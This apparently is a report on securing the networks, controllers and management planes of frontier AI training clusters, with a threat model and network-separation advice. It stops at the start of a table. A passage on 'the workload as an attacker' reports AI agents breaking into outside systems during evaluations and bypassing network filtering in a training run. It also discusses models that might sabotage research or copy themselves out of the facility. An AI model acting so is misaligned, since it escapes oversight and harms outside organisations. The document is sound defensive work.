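# Securing the compute and control-plane infrastructure of frontier AI training clusters

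## The networks and controllers of a training cluster

A frontier training cluster uses thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) as one machine to train a single large AI model over weeks or months. The GPUs sit in racks of servers. Networks connect them, storage systems supply their data and save the results, and pumps and power equipment keep them running. Staff administer nearly all of this remotely, through small controllers inside the equipment and management software, because changing settings in person on several thousand servers is impractical. An intruder who gains the same access may be able to copy the model or halt the training, and perhaps damage the hardware, without touching the training program.

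The control plane is the software that determines what equipment does, such as which route traffic takes or which server runs a job. A management plane is the set of networks, controllers and credentials that people use to configure one kind of equipment, update it, and switch it on or off. On a network switch, the routing software is part of the control plane and the administrator's login is part of the management plane. The two overlap in practice, since anyone who can reconfigure the switch can usually change the routes too.

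### One training step

A job starts when a scheduler, the program that divides servers among jobs, assigns it a set of servers. Each server reads its portion of the training data from storage, and its GPUs run the data through the model and measure the error in the output. Each GPU then uses that error to compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight (adjustable number) in the model that would reduce the error. Different GPUs process different data, so their gradients differ. The cluster adds the gradients up and gives every GPU the same total, an operation called all-reduce. Each GPU then adjusts its weights, and the next step begins. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so GPUs also exchange intermediate results over the network within a step.

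This traffic would be very slow if each server's operating system had to copy every packet. Clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving its operating system. Oracle, describing the GPU clusters it rents out, explains that the network adapters carry out these transfers and can reach both ordinary memory and GPU memory. The operating system's checks don't apply to these transfers, so the adapters and switches have to do any checking.

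The current weights exist only in GPU memory until something saves them. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly. A single failed server can stop a run that has lasted weeks. To limit the loss, clusters usually save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other training state, to storage at intervals. NVIDIA (2025), in its reference architecture for the DGX SuperPOD, a cluster design around its GB200 racks, states that checkpoint files are terabytes in size and that training normally stops during the write. For 2,304 GPUs on demanding work, it suggests storage that can write 250 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a checkpoint of 10 terabytes (an illustrative size) would hold up the run for 40 seconds. The checkpoint is probably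 the best target in the building for a thief, because it contains the whole model in ordinary files.

### Five networks

Vendors count the networks differently. Oracle lists three. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud operators, has four, and NVIDIA's SuperPOD design has five, on four sets of physical equipment. A slightly different set of five is more useful for security. It combines storage and user traffic into one network, since they share switches in the SuperPOD design, and counts the network for power and cooling separately.

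| Network | What it carries | What administers it | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside a rack (NVLink) | Data between the rack's GPUs | Control software on the switch trays; NVIDIA's NMX manager | Scale-up |
| Fabric between racks (InfiniBand or Ethernet) | Gradients and other GPU traffic, by RDMA | On InfiniBand, the subnet manager and NVIDIA's UFM | East-west, back-end, scale-out |
| Front-end network | Training data, checkpoints, user logins, provisioning of servers | Ethernet switch software; DPUs in the servers | North-south, tenant access |
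| Out-of-band management network | Commands to controllers in servers, switches and power shelves | Cluster-management software | Secure management network |
| Facility network | Readings and settings for power and cooling | Building management system | Operational technology |

NVLink is by far the fastest of the cluster's networks. In a GB200 rack, every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, for a total of 1.8 terabytes a second. The same GPU's 400-gigabit adapter on the fabric between racks carries about 0.1 terabytes a second, counting both directions. NVLink also has its own control plane, which is located on the switch trays, according to *Hardware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's GB200 user guide.

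The choice of network technology between racks affects where the control systems run. An InfiniBand fabric depends on a subnet manager, the software that assigns addresses, routes and membership. Oracle notes that the subnet manager runs on the fabric it manages and must exchange messages with the servers' adapters in normal operation. Workload and control traffic therefore share the same network links, and keys are used to separate legitimate commands from forged ones. InfiniBand was designed for a supercomputer under one trusted administration. On its Ethernet fabrics, Oracle keeps the systems that authenticate servers off the fabric, and a server gets no access until those systems admit it.

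On the front-end network, each server connects through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. NVIDIA describes its BlueField-4, one of the newest, as a 64-core processor in one package with a network chip. For GB300 racks, NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* specifies a mode in which the DPU's processor controls the network card and all front-end traffic to the server first passes through a virtual switch on the DPU. This mode matters for security because a rule on that switch can stay in force even after an attacker takes over the server's operating system. The rule covers only front-end traffic, since gradients travel through separate adapters that bypass the DPU.

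The out-of-band management network is used only to administer equipment. Its most important endpoints are the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small computers on the servers' motherboards that run independently of the main operating system, even when the server is off. Administrators control them through a standard interface, either IPMI or the newer Redfish. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can cut and restore power, change start-up settings and install new firmware (the low-level code inside a device), and some known BMC flaws give an attacker full remote access. A GB200 compute tray has three BMCs, its own and one on each of its two DPUs.

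An out-of-band management network is not always physically separate from the networks that carry other traffic. NVIDIA lists the BMCs among the devices that should be physically isolated from users, but in the same design, management traffic has its own small switches only as far as the Ethernet spine of each eight-rack unit. There it moves onto a VXLAN, a virtual network on switches that also carry storage and user traffic. An attacker who controls those spine switches is therefore in a position to reach the management network, which connects the BMCs and the management ports of storage, switches and power equipment. NVIDIA also uses this network to manage both the InfiniBand fabric and NVLink.

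Power and cooling run on operational technology (OT), computers that control physical equipment. In a liquid-cooled cluster, these include the coolant distribution units (CDUs), which combine pumps, a heat exchanger and a controller. The SuperPOD design links the OT network's building management system to the rest of the cluster, and NVIDIA's Mission Control software, which also provisions servers and manages NVLink switches, integrates with the building management system. Even without that link, operators can use Redfish, the same interface they use to reboot servers, to adjust the settings that smooth a GB300 rack's power draw.

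### NIST's four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre by function instead of by wiring, into four zones that NIST first defined for scientific supercomputers. The Computing Zone contains the GPU servers, NVLink and the fabric between racks. The Data Storage Zone holds training data and checkpoints on several tiers of storage. The Access Zone authenticates users and administrators and moves data in and out of the centre. If the centre also serves finished models to customers, the gateway for their requests is usually in this zone. The Management Zone runs the scheduler, identity management, monitoring and the tools that configure everything else.

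These zones cut across the five networks. A compute tray belongs to the Computing Zone, but its BMC connects to the Management Zone over the out-of-band network, so an inventory that assigns each machine to a single zone will miss one of the main ways into the machine. The facility network is in none of the zones, because Guo and Tomlinson leave power, cooling and the building to a parallel effort. That is reasonable for a draft on computing, but it means the four zones do not work as a checklist for a whole site.

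### An invented cluster of 16,128 GPUs

The amount of equipment matters to a defender because an update or inspection has to reach every device. A hypothetical cluster of 224 liquid-cooled racks, with 72 GPUs in each, would have 16,128 GPUs. Each rack has 18 compute trays (flat servers with four GPUs and two CPUs each) and nine NVLink switch trays. A rack draws about 132 kilowatts, so all 224 would draw about 29.6 megawatts, excluding the cooling plant's own consumption. The number of racks is arbitrary but plausible, since the NVIDIA guide for cloud operators allows up to 64 pods of 1,152 GPUs and this cluster would fill 14 of them.

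NVIDIA lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays for the GB200 rack, and Lenovo lists the same counts for its version of the later GB300 rack.

Rack power is less settled. NVIDIA puts the GB200 rack at approximately 120 kilowatts. The 132-kilowatt figure comes from the server maker HPE, which says liquid cooling removes 115 kilowatts of the heat and air removes 17. Supermicro gives an operating range of 125 to 135. For the GB300, HPE gives 132 to 140 kilowatts and NVIDIA up to 142. So 132 is a reasonable working figure, but the total could be anywhere from 26.9 megawatts (at 120 kilowatts per rack) to 31.8 (at 142). NVIDIA tells customers to plan for 1.2 megawatts for every eight compute racks, which comes to 33.6. The next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, would exceed the power budget if the rough figure of 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack in *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a page by the hardware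 vendor 2CRSi, is right.

The fabric between racks is where the invented cluster makes its largest assumption. Suppose that each GPU has one port on the fabric, that every switch has 64 ports and that no tier has less capacity than the one below it. Two tiers of such switches reach at most 2,048 GPUs, so the cluster needs three:

- A leaf switch gives 32 ports to GPUs and 32 to the tier above, so 16,128 GPUs need 504 leaf switches.
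- The spine takes in 16,128 links from below and sends as many upward, which again needs 504 switches.
- Core switches have nothing above them and turn all 64 ports downward, so 252 are enough.

That makes 1,260 switches, which is a minimum because it leaves no port idle. NVIDIA's design instead has a separate set of leaf switches for each of the four GPU positions in a tray, with one switch per rack in each set, so a leaf switch serves only 18 GPUs. Its table lists 512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core switches for 9,216 GPUs, the largest size it covers. Extending the same pattern to 224 racks would take 896 leaf, 672 spine and 252 core switches, or 1,820 in all. The simpler wiring would use 560 fewer switches, but an operator might well pay for the extra ones to get shorter paths and easier repairs.

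| Device | Per rack | In the cluster | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 4,032 | Manufacturer's count |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 2,016 | Manufacturer's count |
| Fabric switches | – | 1,260 | Assumption: every port in use |
| Subtotal | – | 7,308 | |
| DPUs | 18 or 36 | 4,032 or 8,064 | GB300 or GB200 racks |
| Power shelves | 8 | 1,792 | NVIDIA's count |
| Management switches | 2 | 448 | Manufacturer's count |
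| CDUs | 1 | 224 | Assumption: one per rack |

The subtotal of 7,308 is the working figure for managed devices, but it understates how many a defender has to secure. DPUs alone can more than double it. A GB200 tray has two, while NVIDIA lists 18 for a whole GB300 rack, or one per tray. The number of power shelves, which convert the building's supply for the rack, also varies, as Lenovo fits either six or eight. Supermicro offers a 250-kilowatt CDU with its 72-GPU rack. On HPE's figures, one unit could just about carry the liquid heat of two racks, which would halve the number of CDUs. Everything in the table adds up to 13,804 devices on GB300 racks and 17,836 on GB200 racks, excluding storage servers and front-end switches.

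In a GB200 rack, each compute tray and each NVLink switch tray has three ports on the management network, and each power shelf has one. That makes 89 ports per rack, which just fit on the rack's two 48-port switches, and 19,936 across the cluster. Very few machines manage the equipment behind these ports. NVIDIA's GB300 design for large enterprises assumes 12 management nodes, though a cluster of this size might need more. An attacker who took over one of them would control a machine whose legitimate work includes contacting thousands of controllers.

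## Writing the threat model, and how it differs from a campus network's

A threat model records what an organization wants to protect, who might attack it and how they could get in. Operators need one because they cannot defend everything equally well, and the invented cluster has at least 13,804 devices. It helps to work in that order, because a team that starts with the ways in can easily end up with a long list of flaws and no way to rank them.

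### What the cluster has to protect

For most operators, the most important asset to protect is the model weights, including every checkpoint in storage. A thief who copies them skips the cost of training. In 2024 the US research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale. The report cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Those prices are old, but the gap between them explains why weights are worth stealing.

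A training run has integrity if the finished model is the one its developers intended to train. An attacker could compromise the run by changing the data, the code or a checkpoint. Integrity is harder to guard than the weights, because faulty chips corrupt results too. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a processor gets a calculation wrong and nothing reports an error. Small-scale tampering might look much the same, so an operator who blames every odd result on a bad chip could miss an attack.

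Availability means the cluster keeps running. The hardware is itself an asset, since an attacker might damage it or hide malicious code in its firmware. Guo and Tomlinson note that firmware attacks can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

RAND's report deals only with the theft of weights, so a cluster could meet the report's requirements for a high security level and still be easy to halt. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, also covers integrity and availability, and adds research code, training inputs and model outputs to the list of assets. Securing the cluster only partly protects research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, points out that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation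 or a glimpse of a screen.

Operators have to judge how much weight to give sabotage. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that states will have more reason to sabotage each other's AI projects once their models are about equally good. Her argument is about incentives, and the talk gives no example of sabotage against a training cluster, but an operator who plans only for theft is assuming she is wrong.

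An operator's own losses are also a poor guide to what an asset is worth. Nevo observes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company whose model contains a foreign state's hidden backdoor may lose no profit in peacetime. Most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources behind them. Each class has a matching security level, and a system at that level can probably stop attacks of that class.

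| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
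| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. States also bring more to an attack than the budgets suggest, because they can reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for.

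RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment. A disgruntled employee has less money and skill than a gang but starts with access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including designs for custom hardware and software for AI training.

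The requirements for each level include those of the levels below. At SL2, weights stay on servers and off staff laptops. At SL3, authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker must get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, plus hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and defined even the goal cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

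These levels rest on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is useful as a shared vocabulary, but nobody has tested whether a system built to SL4 stops an OC4 attack.

The headcounts may also be going out of date. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI makes attacks cheaper and lowers the skill they require, so one person with a good model may now be able to do what took a small team in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged.

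Published estimates of AI companies' security levels are few and informal. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an undated forum post, reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2 without giving reasons. The post's author found the claim credible and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, most companies could not count on stopping an ordinary operation by a capable state.

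*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's security standard, which covered employees and criminal groups but included state programmes only where they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so targeted state attacks were out of scope. That limit is uncomfortable to read, but stating it is good practice because everyone then knows which risk remains.

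The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly, which is consistent with that finding if a leak does not count as theft. Neither finding is strong evidence about state attacks, since several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

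### Finding the ways in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. An attacker needs only one of them to work, so spending more on patching doesn't protect against an administrator who takes bribes.

Many attack paths require little skill. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even OC1 attackers could use tampered software packages or exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and staff who fall for a deception. Their ratings concern research secrets, but a training cluster has these weaknesses too. Guo and Tomlinson report that in December 2022 attackers used a malicious package to target PyTorch, a widely used library for training models.

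An operator can adapt a general list to a particular cluster by writing down, for each asset, every system and person with power over it. For a checkpoint, these include the storage servers that hold it, the servers' BMCs, the scheduler that determines which jobs can read it, and the people who administer these systems. The exercise tends to lead back to the management planes, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes as a "blast radius multiplier" because a breach there can spread across the cluster.

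### A campus network and a training cluster

Many network engineers learned the job on a campus network, which connects the buildings of a university, hospital or company. Most security products also suit campus networks, and the Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the common standards were not designed for AI training.

| | Campus network | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects | Thousands of people with their own devices, plus guests | Servers the operator chose, and a small staff with wide powers |
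| Main direction of traffic | In and out of the site | Between GPUs inside it |
| Can a firewall inspect it? | Mostly, at the edge | Not on the GPU fabric |
| Equipment | Many makes and ages | Thousands of identical machines |
| One machine fails | A few people notice | The whole job may stop |
| Stopping to patch | In batches, at night | Thousands of GPUs sit idle |
| Physical consequences | Usually doors, lifts and heating | Tens of megawatts of power and cooling |

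**Who connects.** A university cannot choose its students' laptops, but a cluster's operator buys every machine and can list them all, so any unknown device is cause for alarm. This is one of the few rows that favour the cluster. The danger is how much each administrator can do. RAND's experts disagreed over whether the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to a few dozen or fewer, and some thought that neither necessary nor feasible.

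**Direction and inspection of traffic.** A campus firewall inspects traffic where it enters and leaves the network, but most of a training cluster's traffic never passes such a point. Ports on the GPU fabric run at 400 to 800 gigabits a second. If all 16,128 adapters in the invented cluster sent data at the lower rate, the total would be about 6.5 petabits a second. Inspecting it would take about 6,450 firewalls, five times the number of fabric switches, assuming each firewall handles one terabit a second. A firewall in the server's operating system would not help, because RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system. Even with enough firewalls, tampering would be hard to detect, because the traffic is mostly long lists of numbers and a tampered gradient looks like any other.

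**Identical equipment.** A flaw in one model of BMC may affect a few dozen servers on a campus. In the invented cluster, the same flaw could affect 4,032 compute trays. If the cluster used GB200 racks, with three BMCs in each tray, it would have 12,096 BMCs of at most a few types. Uniformity also helps the defender, because a tray with different firmware stands out when all trays should run the same firmware. RAND's SL3 requires frequent comparison with an approved configuration.

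A single tray is 0.025% of the hypothetical cluster's compute trays, yet its failure can stop the whole job. Guo and Tomlinson describe a software technique that reduces the disruption by having the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a step. An attacker who can repeatedly switch trays off would still slow the run badly.

Fully stopping a training run to patch loses 16,128 GPU-hours every hour. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $48,000 an hour, or nearly $1.2 million a day. Operators are therefore tempted to wait until the run ends, which may be weeks away. Meanwhile, Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack has shrunk since 2018. Operators can do some of the patching when hardware failures stop the run anyway, but those stops may be too short to update every device.

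An intruder in the invented cluster's power or cooling controls could stop training and might damage equipment that takes months to replace, whereas a false command to a campus heating system usually makes people uncomfortable.

### Which campus methods carry over

Access controls carry over well from campus networks. RAND's lowest security level includes multi-factor login and least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access it needs. SL3 includes device authentication through the 802.1X standard, which requires a machine to prove its identity before a switch lets it onto the network. All three belong on the front-end and management networks. They take effect when a connection begins and add little or no delay to the traffic that follows.

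Inline inspection, where a device examines packets as they pass, fails on the GPU fabric for the reasons above. It is still practical on the management network, which carries far less data, and at the cluster's connection to outside networks.

Security agents, programs that monitor a computer from inside its operating system, belong on administrators' laptops and management nodes, but they cannot cover the whole cluster. Many BMCs, switches and pump controllers cannot run them. On a compute tray, an agent cannot monitor RDMA transfers, and it takes processor time. In a synchronous job every machine waits for the slowest, so an agent that briefly slows one tray slows them all.

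Quarantining a machine as soon as it behaves oddly is probably the most disruptive campus habit to bring to a training cluster. Suppose a detector wrongly flags each tray once in 1,000 days, a respectable rate on a campus. With 4,032 trays, that makes about four false alarms a day. If each one stopped the job for half an hour, the cluster would lose two hours a day, or 8% of its capacity. An operator could instead preserve the evidence, watch the machine more closely and swap it out at the next checkpoint. That gives a real intruder more time, so the operator should still immediately isolate a management node or checkpoint storage that comes under suspicion.

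### How far the contrast holds

The comparison understates some of the risks on a campus network. Large campuses also run building controls, and a power or ventilation failure in a hospital or research laboratory can be dangerous. Their server rooms contain BMCs, and internet scans have repeatedly found BMCs that ordinary organizations left exposed. A university may even own a small supercomputer with an RDMA fabric. In these respects, a training cluster differs from a campus in scale and in the value of its contents, but the same precautions apply to both.

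A cluster also has an ordinary campus network attached to it, since the researchers who use it work in offices, read email and carry laptops. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' machines. An attacker would probably try those machines before attempting a sophisticated attack on the fabric, and conventional security is the right way to protect them.

The threat model also depends on who owns and uses the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation analysed centres with a single owner and a single user. When customers rent parts of a cluster, the operator no longer controls who connects or what they run. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one customer's data may remain in GPU memory when the next customer's job starts. The differences from a campus network that remain after all these objections are the speed of the GPU fabric and the dependence of a synchronous job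 on every machine.

### The workload as an attacker

On a campus network, an administrator can usually ask whoever started a program what it is for. In a training cluster, the person who started a job may not know everything it will do, because its code uses many outside packages and the model may take actions itself.

Early in training, a model takes no actions, so the danger comes from the job's code and data. Later, developers often let the model write and run programs and receive a score for the result. Companies also use AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, to write code and manage jobs. These agents may hold credentials like an employee's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal assistant with broad access to code could show users secrets they have no permission to see.

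Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among insiders because they act autonomously, but discuss this in only one sentence. Thiergart and colleagues go further and plan for models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves outside the facility, either because an attacker has compromised them or because their aims differ from their developers'. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and leave measures specific to such models to later versions of their draft.

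In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations' systems without authorization during evaluations, and OpenAI also reported that an agent had bypassed network filtering from inside a training run.

AI agents fit poorly into RAND's attacker classes. The insiders in OC3 have access but limited skill and resources, whereas an agent might combine an insider's access with a professional's skill and run as hundreds of copies. It also doesn't need a hostile aim, since crossing a boundary may help it finish its task. Planning for agents as OC4 attackers seems prudent, though this is a judgement, and OC4 could be too low for the next generation of models.

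Every management interface should therefore withstand a hostile program on the servers it manages. A human intruder who has taken over a job is in the same position as a misbehaving model, which makes much of the expense of this protection worthwhile even for an operator who doubts that models will misbehave.

### A threat model for the invented cluster

In this example, one company owns the 16,128 GPUs and uses them to train its own model. Its researchers log in from offices in another city, and the model can run code during the later phases of training. The company plans for OC4 attackers and accepts, in writing, that an OC5 operation might succeed.

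| What to protect | Attack to plan for | Attacker | Likely ways in | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Copying a 10-terabyte checkpoint out of the site | State service (OC4), employee (OC3) | Stolen administrator login, storage servers, management nodes | Highest: nobody can undo a theft |
| Integrity of the run | Small changes to data, code or checkpoints | State service, AI agent | Software packages, storage servers, management nodes | High: may go unnoticed for weeks |
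| Hardware | Hidden changes to firmware, damage through power or cooling | State service | Suppliers, firmware updates, management nodes, facility network | High: thousands of devices to check or replace |
| Other organizations' systems | An agent breaking out and attacking them | AI agent | Servers that run the model's code, outbound connections, borrowed credentials | High: the harm falls on outsiders |
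| Availability | Repeated stops, perhaps with a ransom demand | Criminal group (OC3), state service | Scheduler, subnet manager, BMCs, management nodes | Medium: checkpoints limit the loss |

The priorities are judgements, and another operator could reasonably change them. A company in a close race, for example, might rank availability higher. The table leaves out armed attack, which a private company can do little about, and research secrets that employees know, which need measures outside the cluster.

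A row in the threat model is more useful when it includes numbers. Over a 10-gigabit link, a thief could copy the 10-terabyte checkpoint in a little over two hours, which is probably too quick for anyone to notice and respond. If hardware limited all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take about 93 days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them very useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits are easier to justify for a cluster that only trains models than for a centre that serves customers, because the training cluster has little need to send large amounts of data out.

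Management nodes appear in four of the five rows, and the cluster may have only a dozen of them. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as "Tier-0", the systems whose loss would put everything else at risk. Separating these nodes and their network from everything else is probably the best place to start.

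## Separating the management networks

Operators separate the management networks so that someone who has taken over an office laptop or a training job cannot send commands to a BMC. The minimum is to keep management interfaces off the internet, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required of federal civilian agencies in June 2023. Its directive, *BOD 23-02*, gives an agency 14 days after discovering an exposed interface on a switch, firewall, BMC or similar device to take it off the internet or put a separate access control in front of it. Two weeks after the directive came out, Paganini (2023) reported in *Experts found hundreds of devices within federal networks having internet-exposed management interfaces* that the security company Censys had found hundreds of such devices in a study of more than 50 federal organizations.

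The directive does not bind private companies, and it would be a weak standard for a training cluster anyway. CISA accepts an interface that is open to the whole internal network in its guidance, so a cluster that exposed 12,096 BMCs to every laptop in the office would comply. CISA recommends an isolated management network instead. Building one requires six decisions, and the first concerns the socket on the back of the server.

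### Dedicated ports

Many servers have one network port that the operating system and the BMC share. According to Network World's report on an August 2026 talk by HD Moore of the security company runZero, a settings reset or checksum error can cause the BMC to request a new address on whatever network the port is plugged into. On a shared port, that is the production network, and sometimes the internet. Moore's scan found roughly 51,000 devices answering IPMI requests on the internet. Nearly half of them gave a password hash to anyone who requested it. A hash is a scrambled password that an attacker can try to crack at leisure.

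A dedicated port requires one cable and one switch port per controller. The GB200 design already includes management ports on every tray, so shared ports are more likely on storage and login servers that the operator buys separately. Some BMCs also fall back to a shared port when the dedicated one loses its link, and the operator has to turn that setting off. To watch for shared ports, the operator can list the BMCs' hardware addresses in advance and set an alarm for when one of them requests a network address on the front-end network. This alarm takes little work to set up and should rarely be false.

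### Separate networks for servers, switches and facility equipment

Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, says it separates different kinds of traffic as standard practice in its data centres. Each data centre's out-of-band network is accessible only within that data centre, so an intruder on one site's management network has no direct path to the BMCs at another.

The same idea is useful inside a single site. If servers, switches and facility equipment have separate management networks, a contractor who services the pumps has no path to the BMCs. The facility network also needs its own zones. The operator gives up the convenience of a single console, because one node running NVIDIA's Mission Control with full access would reconnect the three networks. Splitting the work among nodes that can each reach only one network is more trouble but probably worth it.

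The number of extra switches depends on the cabling. In a GB200 version of the invented cluster, two 48-port switches per rack are enough if the compute trays (54 ports), NVLink switch trays (27) and power shelves (eight) share them. Giving each group its own switches in every rack would take four per rack, or 896 instead of 448. If each group's switches serve eight racks, those racks need nine for the compute trays, five for the NVLink switch trays and two for the power shelves. The total of 16 is the same as in the shared design, but cables have to run between racks and the compute tray switches have no spare ports. The fabric switches outside the racks also have management ports, which would add to these totals.

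This separation usually fails when somebody connects a machine to two networks, perhaps for a repair. Regularly scanning each network and comparing the results with the equipment list should reveal the machine.

### Rules between controllers

Isolating the management network from other networks does little to stop an attacker who is already inside it. Cloudflare describes a flaw in two common BMC chips that let malware on a server read and write the memory of that server's own BMC. From there, the attacker is on the management network without logging in. Moore estimated that an attacker could get into about one in three BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password, up from 12% before the flaws he disclosed. On a management network with no internal barriers, one compromised tray could give access to thousands of others.

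BMCs rarely need to communicate with each other, so the switches can drop everything a BMC sends except traffic to the management nodes and the servers that administrators log in through. With 12,096 BMCs, this rule blocks connections between about 73 million possible pairs. With 12 management nodes, about 145,000 permitted connections remain. One layout in CISA's guidance similarly divides the management network into small segments behind a policy enforcement point, a device that checks each connection against the access rules.

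The rule costs little in equipment, but the operator has to find out whether any vendor tool relies on controllers discovering their neighbours. If a technician replaces a switch and forgets to apply the rule, everything keeps working, and nobody notices until an intruder uses the gap. A small test device on each management switch could try to reach its neighbours every night and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

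### Jump hosts

A jump host is a server that administrators must log in to before they can reach the management network. It should run nothing else, so that it has few flaws to exploit. Cloudflare restricts connections to its jump hosts with its own access-control service. In its guidance, CISA also accepts a jump host and says that the access check should happen on a separate device from the management interface. Otherwise a flaw in the interface could defeat the check too.

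Passwords are not enough to protect administrator logins, because an administrator can be tricked into typing one into a fake login page. A hardware security key works only on the genuine site. Anthropic lists hardware keys among its controls in its May 2025 report on ASL-3, the security standard it applied to Claude Opus 4. The company also requires a second person to approve high-privilege access, which then expires automatically.

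A jump host slows administrators down and is a very attractive target. Whoever controls it can watch every session and perhaps take one over, so the session recordings should go to a machine that the jump host's administrators cannot alter. The recordings also help find people who bypass the jump host. Cloudflare logs all BMC activity by default, and an operator who does the same can look for BMC commands that match neither a recorded session nor an automated task on a management node.

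### Accounts outside the corporate directory

Most companies keep staff accounts in one central directory. If the jump host trusts that directory, an intruder who controls it can create an administrator account and log in. Hardware keys do not help if the intruder can also register a new key. Cluster administrators should therefore have accounts in a small, separate directory that the corporate directory's administrators cannot change.

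The argument against a second directory is that it is easy to neglect. Anthropic lists single sign-on among its controls, which lets the company shut off a departing employee's access in one place. With two directories, someone has to remember to remove the employee from the other one. A daily comparison with the staff list would catch most forgotten accounts, and is manageable with a few dozen administrators. The BMCs also have local accounts. Cloudflare disables the default ones and regularly changes the passwords of any permanent accounts it keeps.

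Cluster logins may depend on the corporate directory without anyone noticing until the directory goes down and administrators cannot log in. Disconnecting the directory on purpose is a better way to discover this dependency.

### Emergency access and Facebook's outage

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, now Meta, accidentally disconnected its data centres from one another and from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer doing routine maintenance ran a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that joins the data centres. The command instead took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

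The company's DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that the fault was local. All of them then withdrew at once, and without DNS, many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate stopped working.

Facebook writes that its "primary and out-of-band network access was down", so it sent engineers to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed their entry and tamper-resistant equipment slowed their work. The company does not explain why the out-of-band network failed. Metz (2021), an outsider, guessed in *FB Outage AAR I*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that staff did not have the out-of-band addresses to hand and had relied on DNS to supply them. That mistake would be easy to make.

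An emergency route to a cluster should therefore share as little as possible with the normal one. It needs its own connection from a different carrier, its own switches and power, and login accounts stored on site. The addresses should be on paper or on a laptop in a safe. An operator who copied Cloudflare's arrangement would also need another way in, in case the access-control service failed.

Attackers can also use the emergency route. Under CISA's guidance, serial ports, the simple text connections often used for repairs, are management interfaces once a console server connects them to a network. The emergency route should require hardware keys and record its sessions like any other. It could also stay unplugged until two people connect it by hand, which would add minutes to a recovery and require staff on site. Facebook judged that its security was worth a slower recovery from a rare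 event. That seems right for a cluster too, provided the operator has measured the delay.

An emergency route can be broken for years without anyone knowing, so operators need drills that switch off the main network, DNS and the directory. Facebook had long practised taking whole regions offline, and credits those drills with helping it restart safely. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring it suddenly could have damaged electrical systems. The invented cluster's 29.6 megawatts is in the same range.

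### Virtual networks, separate switches and data diodes

An operator can enforce these boundaries with settings, with separate equipment or with physics.

| | Virtual networks on shared switches | Physically separate switches | Data diodes |
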